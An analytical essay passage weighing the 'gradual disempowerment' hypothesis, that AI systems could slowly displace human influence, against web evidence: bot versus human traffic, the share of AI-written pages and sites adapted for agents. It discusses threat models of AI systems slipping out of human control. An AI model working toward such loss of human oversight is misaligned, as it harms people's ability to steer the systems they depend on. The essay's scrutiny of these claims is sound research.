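Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition will eventually displace those who resist. Jedlička's own history partly supports their answer, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and he doesn't present his framework as a complete predictive model. His criticism is strongest against the claim that the process would run smoothly to its end, but it doesn't show that the process can't start.

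Others expect people to use AI to correct such problems. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Carl Shulman called the in-between scenarios unstable. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and would largely undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such things, he expected them to lose nearly all their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond. An agent that filters its user's feed on her instructions would be a small example of what Shulman expected. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that companies and states can afford stronger agents than individual users can.

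A slow problem leaves time to respond only if somebody notices it, and this theory is hard to test because it fits opposite outcomes. It predicts that people will become poorer, but if they become richer, their prosperity may be hiding the loss. Kulveit and colleagues say that growth could mask the shift. They also admit that many systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people, and they leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie. They propose several measures but don't say what result would count against the theory.

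In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) writes that a stable state of human irrelevance "would be invisible because it would be gradual". In his simulation, standard safeguards only postpone the point of no return, from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. The simulation works out the consequences of Sahoo's assumptions but doesn't test them. If the decline really were invisible until it was irreversible, we couldn't tell from observation whether he is right until it was too late.

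The theory can be rescued from this, I think most fairly, by concentrating on its middle step.

The disempowerment hypothesis predicts that a system will respond to people less as it comes to need them less. The web is one of the few places to test this, because machines have already taken over much of the activity there.

### What would make it a precursor

A web full of agents might only resemble human disempowerment, because automation can remove human work and still serve human purposes. Lifts once had attendants, and when passengers began to press the buttons themselves, the lifts still stopped at the floors passengers wanted.

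To count as a precursor, the web would have to show the effect the theory predicts, and from the cause it names. Suppose households begin to want quieter kettles. If agents pass this on and manufacturers respond as quickly as they did when people browsed, people have given up some looking and choosing but no influence over what the market offers. If manufacturers instead compete on whatever agents reward, such as longer lists of specifications, while buyers go on complaining about the noise, the market has drifted away from what buyers want, as the theory predicts.

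Even then, the absence of people might not be the cause. Monopolies, fraud and falling advertising prices can all make websites worse. The theory gains support only if responsiveness falls after machines replace people, and falls further than in similar markets where they haven't. Competition would also have to reinforce the decline. If a shop that listens to buyers can still win them back from one that caters only to software, the market is correcting itself.

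It also matters whether people can go back to using the web themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes asking whether delegation remains reversible in practice, since an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and still have no workable alternative to it. A shopper who distrusts her assistant can now close it and visit a shop's website. If so few people did this that shops stopped maintaining pages a person could use, she would still have the right to browse, but there would be no shop websites she could use.

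All of this could happen while people still paid for everything. The disempowerment would then be limited and relative, because buyers who were unhappy enough could stop spending and the activity would shrink. An early case of the production web would have to continue even after people stopped paying.

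## How much web traffic comes from machines?

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots (automated visitors of every kind) had "passed human traffic online for the first time in the Internet's history". Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gives the split as 57.5% bots and 42.5% people. Those figures cover requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network, and bots had been ahead at least once before.

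### Earlier bot majorities

Bots already made most HTML requests in Cloudflare's data for 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that people made an average of 43.5% of requests that year, Googlebot 4.5%, other AI bots 4.2% and non-AI bots 47.9%. Bots averaged 56.5% in total, one percentage point less than the figure reported in the news in 2026. Belson reports that in early June 2025 non-AI bots alone were 25 points ahead of people, so people can't have made more than 37.5% of requests then. By 2 December, people's share was back at 47%. Prince conceded that the data on when bots overtook people were "a bit messy".

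Reports of bot majorities also long predate AI assistants. Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) covers 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites. For the same year, Distil Networks' *2015 Bad Bot Landscape Report* (2015) put bots at only about 45% on a different network. Thales (2026), the French company that now owns Imperva, reports that people's share rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019, then fell to 47% in 2025. Thales calls 2025 the second year in which bots outnumbered people, so the crossover in its data came in 2024. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates that crossover to 2023, when the two were about level.

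The companies' estimates for a single year differ by 16 points, which is more than most of the changes that have made headlines since. We need to know what each company counts before we can interpret a trend.

### Pages, files and networks

Opening a page usually takes many requests. A person's browser requests the HTML and then the images, styles and scripts, while a crawler collecting only text can stop after the HTML. Bots therefore make up a larger share of HTML requests than of all requests. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare's public data, puts bots at 35.2% of all requests in mid-June.

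The two June figures are consistent if a person's browser makes about two and a half times as many requests per page as the average bot. If bots made one request per page, then for every 100 pages opened, they would make 57.5 requests and people would make about 106 (42.5 × 2.5), so bots would account for 35% of requests.

| Measurement | Period | What it counts | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belson | Average of 2025 | Requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network | 56.5% |
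| Tom's Hardware, from Cloudflare | Early June 2026 | Requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network | 57.5% |
| TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare | July to September 2025 | All requests on Cloudflare's network | 30.1% |
| TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare | July to September 2026 | All requests on Cloudflare's network | 35.5% |
| Thales | 2025 | Traffic that Thales observes | 53% |

flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on a personal blog, accuses Prince of picking the HTML figure to sell Cloudflare's service for charging crawlers. The post is right that "human traffic online" suggests all traffic, where people still have a clear majority. But HTML requests are a sensible measure if the question is who opens pages. Neither count measures time. Someone who watches a film for two hours may open one page, and Tom's Hardware notes that people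 still account for most of the time spent online.

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) makes the bolder claim that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold". All bots together crossed that threshold, and agents are a very small part of them.

Thales and HUMAN Security, another security company, see the traffic of organisations that pay for protection from bots. These organisations presumably have more trouble with bots than most, as Distil Networks warned about its own customers in 2015. Thales classes 40% of all traffic it observes as bad bots, such as password-guessers and unwanted scrapers, and 13% as good bots. Thales writes "of that" before the 40% figure, just after giving the 53% total for bots, so a reader could easily mistake it for 40% of bot traffic.

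The share of requests that come from bots varies widely by country. In June, it was 76.6% in Singapore and 11.8% in Mexico. Singapore has many data centres, which is where bots run. The American figure of 49.4% also depends on where companies rent servers, so it does not show that bots do half of American browsing.

### Mistaken identity

A request doesn't come with proof of whether a person or a program sent it, so each company has to estimate. Cloudflare gives each request a score from 1 to 99, where 1 means the company is quite certain a program sent it (*Bot scores*). In its public statistics, Cloudflare counts requests that score below 30 as bots and the rest as people (*Bot classes*).

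If Cloudflare changes how it scores requests, the measured bot share changes even if nobody's behaviour does. On 24 September 2026, bots' share of all requests rose by about two percentage points overnight, with jumps on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, which seems much more likely than habits changing in all three countries at once.

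Some programs are mistaken for people. In 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of sending 3 to 6 million requests a day that claimed to come from Chrome on a Mac, in addition to 20 to 25 million a day under its own name. Cloudflare detected those requests, but any automated traffic it misses, including agents in ordinary browsers, is counted as human. Thales believes that most AI-driven automation goes unidentified, though it sells detection and so has a commercial interest in that view.

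Some ordinary scrapers also pose as AI crawlers. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant portion of requests labelled as ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' machines. Site owners often let well-known AI crawlers through, so a scraper can gain access by using their names.

Detection systems also mistake people for bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which these systems gave real visitors "soft blocks" 7% to 15% of the time. Those visitors may have had to solve a puzzle, or they may have given up and left.

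Errors of this size would shift the estimate of people's share by four to five percentage points. If Cloudflare mistook one in ten of people's page requests for a bot's and made no mistakes the other way, people's true share in June would have been about 47%, not 42.5%. If instead one in ten of the requests it counted as human came from an agent, people's true share would have been about 38%.

The traffic that Cloudflare classifies as human does seem to come mostly from people. People use their phones more at weekends, and the mobile share of this traffic rose by about five percentage points at the weekend in each of nine consecutive weeks. The mobile share of bot traffic rose by less than one point on average. A modest number of disguised agents could still be counted as human without noticeably changing this pattern.

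### What the machines come for

Most bots on Cloudflare's network in 2025 were unrelated to AI. They included search crawlers, tools that study search rankings, programs that check whether a site is up, and programs that create previews of links pasted into chats. Others scraped prices or tried stolen passwords.

According to TechnologyChecker, training accounted for 47.6% of AI crawling from July to September 2026, crawlers with mixed purposes for 38.9%, search for 8.3% and fetches triggered by a user for 3.7%. Such figures are easy to misquote as shares of all traffic. PPC Land reported that in early June training crawlers made up 50.6% of total traffic and search crawlers 10.7%. Those add up to 61.3%, more than the 57.4% it gave for all bots combined, so they can't be shares of all traffic.

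In September, Cloudflare revised its historical data on crawl purposes and reclassified a good deal of crawling from search to training. This raised training's reported share for August from 40% to 48%, though the crawling itself had not changed.

User-triggered fetches are the ones with a person waiting at the other end, and estimates of their share differ widely.

| Source | Period | Share of what | User-triggered fetches |
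|---|---|---|---|
| TechnologyChecker, from Cloudflare | July to September 2026 | Requests from AI crawlers | 3.7% |
| Thales | 2025 | AI traffic that Thales could detect | 15% |
| HUMAN Security | 2025 | AI-driven traffic on customers' sites | 31.8% for ChatGPT-User alone |

HUMAN's customers are heavily concentrated in shopping, media and travel, which people often ask assistants about. Cloudflare's figure of 2.7% for user-triggered AI crawling is probably too low. In the four weeks to 1 August, Claude-User, which opens pages when someone asks Anthropic's assistant a question, made 7.6% of requests from all bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified. AI crawlers are only some of those bots, so Claude-User alone should have made up more than 7.6% of AI crawling. Cloudflare must be leaving Claude-User out of the user-triggered category or counting the two in different ways.

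Even on the highest estimate, few page requests came from a machine while a person waited for the result. AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025. If a third of those requests were made to answer a user's question, they made up about 1.4% of all page requests. The share has probably risen since, because user-triggered fetching grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. It would still have to be many times larger to account for most machine traffic.

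Agents that click, fill in forms and sometimes buy are rarer. HUMAN reports that their traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, from what it calls a very low base. In December 2025 they made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN's chief executive said that about 2% of the traffic the company observed was agentic and about half was machine-made. That 2% looks like the 1.7% figure applied to all observed traffic instead of AI-driven traffic. If machines made half the traffic, 1.7% of AI-driven traffic would be less than 1% of the total, even if all the machine traffic were AI-driven.

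Agent traffic hasn't grown steadily. PPC Land reports that it fell 4.3% in May 2026. About 77% of agents' activity in 2025 was on product and search pages, and 2.3% was on checkout pages, which an agent can reach without placing an order.

Most machine requests, then, have no person waiting for the response, but they can still be made on someone's behalf. A program that checks a shop's website at four in the morning runs for a shopkeeper who is asleep, and a training crawler runs for a company that hopes to sell people a better model. A password thief's bot also acts for a person, though for a harmful purpose.

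### One question, thirty pages

Suppose 100 people have one question each, and some of them give it to an assistant and open no pages themselves. The assistant opens 30 pages where a person would open three. This tenfold ratio is invented but plausible, since a panellist quoted in IBM's *The web’s top user?* (2026) says that one request to a research agent can set off about 20 searches.

| People who use the assistant | Pages people open | Pages assistants open | Bot share | Questions people wanted answered |
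|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 297 | 30 | 9% | 100 |
| 10 | 270 | 300 | 53% | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 91% | 100 |

Bots account for most of the traffic once about one person in eleven delegates, even though 90 of the 100 people still browse as before. More generally, if an assistant opens *k* times as many pages as a person, bots pass 50% when more than 1 in *k* + 1 people use it. In every row, each page was fetched because somebody wanted to know about kettles.

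Now suppose the ten assistants answer from saved copies of the pages. They open no pages, people open 270, and the bot share is zero, even though ten people have still stopped looking at kettle sites. The bot share can therefore exaggerate the loss of human attention or not reflect it at all, depending on how the software gets its text.

This doesn't explain the majority that Cloudflare measured, since user-triggered fetches are too small a part of it. But if assistants become more popular, this alone could make the bot share rise very fast. The share would fall, without affecting anyone who reads the web, if crawlers skipped pages that hadn't changed since their last visit. PPC Land cites a Cloudflare finding that more than half of the crawls by well-behaved bots fetch such pages.

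### From traffic to steering

Human web traffic grew in 2025, even as bots' share of the total rose. On HUMAN's network, human traffic rose by 3.1% and automated traffic by 23.5%. On Cloudflare's, traffic excluding bots ended the year up to 19% above its January level. Bots were mostly adding to human traffic rather than replacing it. These totals include much more than reading articles, so they are consistent with the fall in publishers' search visits, but they are evidence against a decline in human attention to the web as a whole.

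We also can't tell from the machine share of traffic whose wants a request serves, if any. PPC Land mentions a case from the hosting company Kinsta in which a single crawler requested shopping-cart pages 3.75 million times in one day. Presumably no one wanted that many requests. A fault like this wastes money, but somebody pays for the crawler and can fix it, so it isn't an economy running for its own sake.

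Machine traffic can more directly change what people are offered, by costing site owners money. In a comment on the Tom's Hardware article, the owner of a small message board that had been open for decades says crawlers used tens of gigabytes a day and repeatedly knocked it offline. Only registered members can read it now. This is one person's account, but site owners in general have become less willing to serve crawlers. Crawlers received an error or a refusal for 37% of their requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, though some of those pages may not have existed.

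The number of requests and the cost of serving them forced the change. The board's readers were still interested, and its owner did not want to close it to strangers. If human visits had doubled in the same months, machines would have made up a smaller share of the traffic, but the board would have gone offline just as often.

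## How much newly published web text is written by AI?

Software now fetches web pages and also writes a good part of them. Recent estimates of AI's share range from 10% to 50%, and they differ mostly because the studies count different pages.

### Three estimates

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The snapshots run from January 2021 to July 2026. Open Pangram, a free detection program, scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. These made up 10% of the July 2026 sample and 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random selection.

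Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new websites. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled pages that the Internet Archive had first saved that month, taking at most one per site. They ran the longest paragraph from each page through Pangram's commercial detector, excluding paragraphs that had fewer than 100 words or weren't in English. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

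The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency. It averages the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles and list articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. AI wrote most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and in 48% after two years. Since early 2025 the share has stayed at about 50%. Even that is far below the forecast in a 2022 Europol report, mentioned in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

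### Old pages, new pages and articles

Pew's 10% figure applies to all pages online, including many older than ChatGPT, while its 35% figure applies only to new pages. The two are consistent if about 29% of the pages in the sample date from after ChatGPT's release, since 35% of 29% is about 10%. Dolezal and colleagues also measured new pages and got the same 35% from a different archive a year earlier.

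Graphite's 50% figure also covers newly published text, but only articles. Articles are long and expensive to commission, so a publisher saves more by automating them than by automating a contact page.

In the largest study so far, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate was 30% for pages of 300 words or more, about twice the share for shorter pages.

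Among English pages alone, the share was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure for nearly the same month. Both studies used the same archive and main detector. One reason for the difference is that Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about two in five pages. They also corrected for AI text that the detector misses. They calculate that without the text filter, the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. That is still more than Pew's 10%, and the remaining gap may come from the detector's settings. Their settings flagged 5.2% of .com pages from before 2022, while Pew's flagged about 1%.

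*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counted websites instead of pages. It tested 15 pages from each of 117,000 sites to find those where AI had written most of the prose with little human input. Such sites made up 2.0% of the total in late 2022 and 20.9% in 2026.

| Study | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
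| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page from each | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | January to March 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| He and colleagues | Sites with mostly AI-written prose | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

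Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had plateaued, while Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages, old and new, was growing faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in 2023 and 2024. The overall share can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off, because new pages still contain more AI text than old ones. But if people publish at a steady rate, that rise should slow. The acceleration suggests that something outside Graphite's sample is changing. People may be publishing more pages, using AI for pages that aren't articles, or rewriting old pages with it.

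### What a detector can tell

Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars, the detector that He and colleagues used, needs no such examples. It measures how well a language model can predict each word of a text, and compares this with how predictable another model's choices would be in the same places. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a text that is unusually easy to predict probably came from one. The method fails on human text that models have memorised, and it flagged a website that hosts the Bible as AI-written.

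Even a small rate of false alarms matters when AI text is rare. In an example from He and colleagues, 5% of sites are mostly AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, so about one in six flagged sites would be a false alarm. They reduced their own false-alarm rate to 0.12% of sites by combining the scores of 15 pages.

We can correct a measured share for both kinds of error. The flagged pages consist of the AI pages that the detector catches and the human pages that it flags by mistake:

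measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 9.35% of .com pages in early 2026, up from 1.09% in early 2021. Hardly anyone was publishing AI text in early 2021, so we can treat the earlier figure as the detector's false-positive rate. If the detector catches 90% of AI pages, the true share in early 2026 is (9.35 − 1.09) / (90 − 1.09), or about 9.3%. This is close to the measured share because the false positives and the missed pages almost cancel out. If the detector catches only 60%, the true share is about 14%.

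Visokay and colleagues tested the same detector on several collections of English text that it hadn't seen in training, and it caught between 66% and 100% of the AI text. It caught 72% of one large collection of fully AI-generated text, and correcting for that rate would put Pew's .com share at about 12%. Pew's stricter setting probably catches less, so the true share could be higher. In other languages the detector caught only 36%, so estimates for the non-English web are much less reliable. Correcting Graphite's result for detector errors only moves it from 49.9% to about 49.6%, because its three detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of older articles and missed about 1% of test articles on average.

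These estimates assume that the false-positive rate from before ChatGPT still holds. It may not, for instance if people have picked up phrasing from the AI text they read. In a pilot on part of their data, Visokay and colleagues let the rate drift over time. This model fit about as well as their main one, but its estimate of the AI share at the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The rise since 2022 is well established, but the exact level depends on the current false-positive rate, which nobody can check without knowing who wrote the pages.

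Detectors also disagree about text that a person and an AI wrote together. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on essays and scientific texts with a known share of AI writing. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-written. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than one-quarter AI-written. A human essay with some AI editing could therefore count toward Pew's 10% or Dolezal's 35%. It probably would not count toward the 20.9% that He and colleagues found, because their method flagged at most three of 328 sites after they had language models polish the sites' human-written text.

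### Which feared effects have appeared?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. They asked 853 American adults whether they shared these fears, then checked whether each feared problem had grown month by month along with the share of AI text.

| Fear | People who agreed | Did it rise with the share of AI text? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas and viewpoints | 61% | Yes |
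| A more cheerful, sanitised tone | 72% | Yes |
| More factual errors | 75% | No clear sign |
| A uniform writing style | 83% | No clear sign |
| Fewer links to outside sources | 70% | No clear sign |
| Longer text with less content | 61% | No clear sign |

On average, AI-written and AI-assisted texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other texts were, and their score for positive tone was about twice as high. Part of both differences may come from the kinds of site that use AI, because He and colleagues found that mostly AI-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do, and shops already wrote in a positive tone before ChatGPT. If the loss of variety is real, it would weaken readers' influence somewhat, since they can only click on what somebody has published.

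The tests behind the negative results could have missed real effects. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.34 to be statistically significant, and the one for uniform style was 0.24. The style test also compared three-letter sequences, which could easily miss a shared turn of phrase. For accuracy, 50 people each checked claims from five articles. This covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight per month, too few to detect anything but a large change. Bestvater and colleagues counted phrases directly in pages published since ChatGPT's release. They found that em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and early 2026, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" almost three times as common. So some writing habits are spreading, even if individual styles haven't disappeared.

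### What people actually read

A count of pages treats one that nobody opens the same as one with a million readers. Suppose ten new kettle reviews appear, five of them AI-written, and people view them 1,000 times in total. If the AI-written reviews get only 50 of those views, AI wrote half of the reviews but 5% of what people read. The second figure is the exposure-weighted share:

exposure-weighted share = views of AI-written pages / views of all pages

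Nobody has measured this for the whole web, but there are estimates for search results. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. Its detector classified 14% of the articles as AI-written, and 7% of those ranked first. People click the top results most, so the share weighted by clicks should lie between the two. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the figures to about 10% and 3%.

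Graphite contrasts the 14% AI share in search results with the half of new articles that AI writes. This exaggerates how badly AI articles do in search, because the results include many articles from before ChatGPT. A study by He and colleagues used the same method to measure search results and the wider web, and found a smaller gap. Mostly AI-written sites made up 13.6% of the sites in Bing's results for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, compared with 20.9% of sites in Common Crawl in 2026. Some of that difference must come from the Common Crawl sample being later. At least one mostly AI-written site appeared in the top 20 results for about two-thirds of the questions.

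AI assistants cite AI-written pages at a similar rate. Graphite found that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and by Perplexity were AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and judged about 16% of the cited sources to be AI-generated. It counted each source once, however many answers cited it, so this share isn't weighted by how often people see each source either. The share could rise if models turn out to be biased toward AI-written text when selecting sources.

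Links between websites allow a rough estimate for the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that reflects how much time someone following links at random would spend on a site. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, 13.2% in the next tier, and 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The top tier would get 30% of the random visitor's time but holds only about 4% of pages, averaged over the study.

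The AI share rises steadily from the top tier to the bottom, so the three middle tiers must lie between 13.2% and 27.5%. Weighting each tier by the surfer's time gives an overall AI share of 16% to 21%, slightly below the 23.6% for pages. Real people don't follow links at random, and they probably spend much more of their time on a few large sites.

Properly measuring how much AI text people read would require records of which pages they view and for how long. It would also need to cover what Common Crawl omits, such as apps, much of social media, and sites that require a login or block crawlers. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite evidence that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation. If these news sites also use less AI, the crawled web contains more AI text than the web that people read. An audit by Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay and colleagues,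 found detectable AI use in only about 9% of American newspaper articles in summer 2025.

A larger omission has the opposite effect, because no sample of web pages contains Google's AI Overviews, which are themselves AI-written. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) puts their reach at over 2 billion users. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, two in five searches showed an Overview, so the most prominent text on those pages was AI-written even if people wrote every site below it. Nearly 30% of the domains that Overviews cite don't appear on the first page of results, so search rankings don't fully show which pages the summaries draw on. If reading summaries and chatbot answers counts, the exposure-weighted AI share could well be higher than the AI share of pages.

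### Who wants the text?

People may still be steering the web even if AI writes a large share of it, including what people read. For example, a woman who makes kettles and writes English poorly might ask a model for a product page, correct the capacity, delete a boast about the spout and publish the result. A detector would probably flag the page as AI-written, but she would have decided what to sell and what to say about it, and her customers would complain if the page misled them. Dolezal and colleagues similarly expect AI to help non-native speakers take part in online discussions. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) adds that many articles now mix human and AI work, which makes authorship a poor guide to who made the decisions.

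Much of the growth in AI text is on sites for businesses that plausibly still need to attract human customers, even when AI writes the pages. The two lowest tiers in Visokay and colleagues' study account for 79% of the increase in AI text since 2021. Their examples from these tiers include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant.

Other sites have weaker ties to their readers. He and colleagues found that many mostly AI-written sites share an owner. These sites are also less likely than others to offer subscriptions or otherwise try to keep visitors, and they appear to make their money from people who come once. Their owners still have to attract clicks, but they lose little if visitors leave disappointed. When an article costs almost nothing to write, they can also publish thousands and let a few successes pay for the rest. People have therefore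 lost some influence over these sites. Content farms worked this way before language models, but AI makes the method cheaper.

Site owners have begun to write text for AI systems, so some pages may have no intended human reader. Even then, a person may have asked the question that the text helps to answer.

Graphite suggests that publishers stopped increasing their use of AI, producing the plateau it found, because AI-written articles did badly in search. If correct, this would be evidence that readers still have influence. Their clicks affect search rankings, so they would have been limiting the supply of AI-written articles without knowing which ones those were. Graphite hasn't tested this explanation, and it sells advice on search traffic. Publishers might also have learned to produce AI text that detectors miss. Graphite's detectors caught nearly all the articles it generated with three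 recent models, but it used a simple prompt and didn't try to disguise the results.

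## Are websites being redesigned for machine readers?

Many site owners now publish material for AI systems alongside the pages they publish for people. Whether this weakens people's influence depends on what changes. A shop that adds a plain-text list of the kettles it already sells, at the same prices, is only giving machines another way to find the same goods. But if it stopped stocking a quiet kettle because agents compare kettles by wattage and ignore noise, customers who still browse the site themselves would lose that choice too. Changing how the shop describes its kettles falls between these cases, because it leaves the stock alone but can affect which kettle sells.

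### How the new formats work

An agent that opens an ordinary shop page for a kettle has to pick out the price from among menus, scripts and layout. Structured product data labels each fact, so the agent can read "price: 39.99" and "capacity: 1.7 litres" without guessing. *Agentic Commerce (1/3)* (2026), by Activant Capital, an investment firm with stakes in this business, argues that sellers of batteries and USB cables are only as visible to agents as their data, because few buyers care who made the product. The labels help less with a kettle's looks. If the data has no entry for noise, an agent will struggle to find a quiet kettle, however much the buyer wants one.

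A site can also offer its pages in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. The agent adds a line to its request to say it prefers Markdown, and the server leaves out the layout. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, an April 2026 Cloudflare post by Jesus and Morrison, reports that this cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by up to 80%. People who open the page in a browser see no difference.

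Jeremy Howard, co-founder of Answer.AI, proposed a third format, llms.txt, in September 2024. It is a Markdown file at a fixed address on a site, with a short summary and an annotated list of the most important pages. It can't block crawlers, and unlike robots.txt, it isn't meant to set rules for their access.

With a tool interface, an agent can do more than read. Companies have long offered APIs (application programming interfaces), sets of commands that their servers accept from other programs. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, adds a description of each command so that an AI model can tell what it does and what inputs it needs. Instead of opening a shop's search page and dragging a price slider, the agent sends "kettle" and "40" to the shop's search tool and gets a list back.

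### Published more often than read

Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file depend heavily on the sample. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found one on 11.7% of the hosts it sampled. Linehan's *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (2026) found one on 28% of 137,210 domains that use analytics from Ahrefs, a marketing-software company whose customers know more about search optimisation than most site owners.

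Programs rarely read these files. In May 2026, 97% of those in Linehan's sample received no requests. The rest received about 22,000. Named AI bots made 19.5% of these requests, slightly less than the share from tools that audit sites for search optimisation. Programs that fetch pages to answer people's questions made 792 requests that month, or about one for every 48 files. Slack's link-preview bot fetched the files more often than Perplexity's search crawler did.

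Most site owners didn't write their llms.txt files themselves. About two-thirds of the 584,107 files that Common Crawl analysed came from templates, and the site builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. About 23% contained no links, though listing links is the format's main purpose, and 2.5% only advertised a domain for sale. The spread of llms.txt is therefore mostly evidence of decisions by a few software vendors, not of site owners choosing to cater to machine readers.

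Other formats are rarer on popular sites. Of the 200,000 most visited domains, Jesus and Morrison scanned those that agents might plausibly need. They found that 3.9% served Markdown on request, and fewer than 15 sites published a standard description of their MCP tools or a catalogue of their APIs. The second figure probably understates how many sites have MCP tools, since the llms.txt files on roughly 240,000 mostly smaller Wix sites direct agents to an MCP address. In February 2026, only three of the seven agents Cloudflare tested requested Markdown by default.

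Software development is the exception, because agents already read a great deal there. *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* (Banna, June 2026) reported that agents accounted for nearly 40% of traffic to the payment company Stripe's documentation. They also made 70% of requests for API resources through its command-line tool, which programmers use by typing instructions. The 70% is not a share of Stripe's payments. The tool was a niche product for years until agents started using it, usually to help somebody build software.

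Few developers design mainly for agents. Postman's *State of the API Report* (2025), a survey of more than 5,700 developers, architects and executives, found that 7% designed their APIs primarily for AI agents or other machine use. Another 13% designed equally for people and agents, and 5% were moving from one to the other. Osmonbekov later reported that about 25% design for agents "as the primary end consumer", apparently by adding all three groups together. The share has probably grown since Postman's survey. In November 2026, Pogorelec's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* reported that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs.

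### Buying without a checkout page

Two competing protocols extend this approach to shopping. OpenAI and Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify, Walmart and Target. Both let an agent find and order a product by exchanging messages with the seller's software instead of using a storefront and checkout form. A retailer that uses Stripe's service connects its catalogue once, and Stripe then makes the products readable to several companies' agents and handles payment and fraud checks. The retailer remains the legal seller and does not have to change its products or prices.

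Agents can also buy data and small online services through protocols that revive "402 Payment Required", a response code that websites have rarely used since 1997. The agent requests something, the server replies with the code and a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Will Gaybrick, a Stripe president, demonstrated such a purchase in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* on 29 April 2026. He asked an agent for a $2 review of an API. The agent found the price and sent him to a payment app, where he approved the purchase with his thumbprint. Gaybrick called this "fully autonomous", but he had asked for the review and approved its price himself, leaving the agent to handle the checkout.

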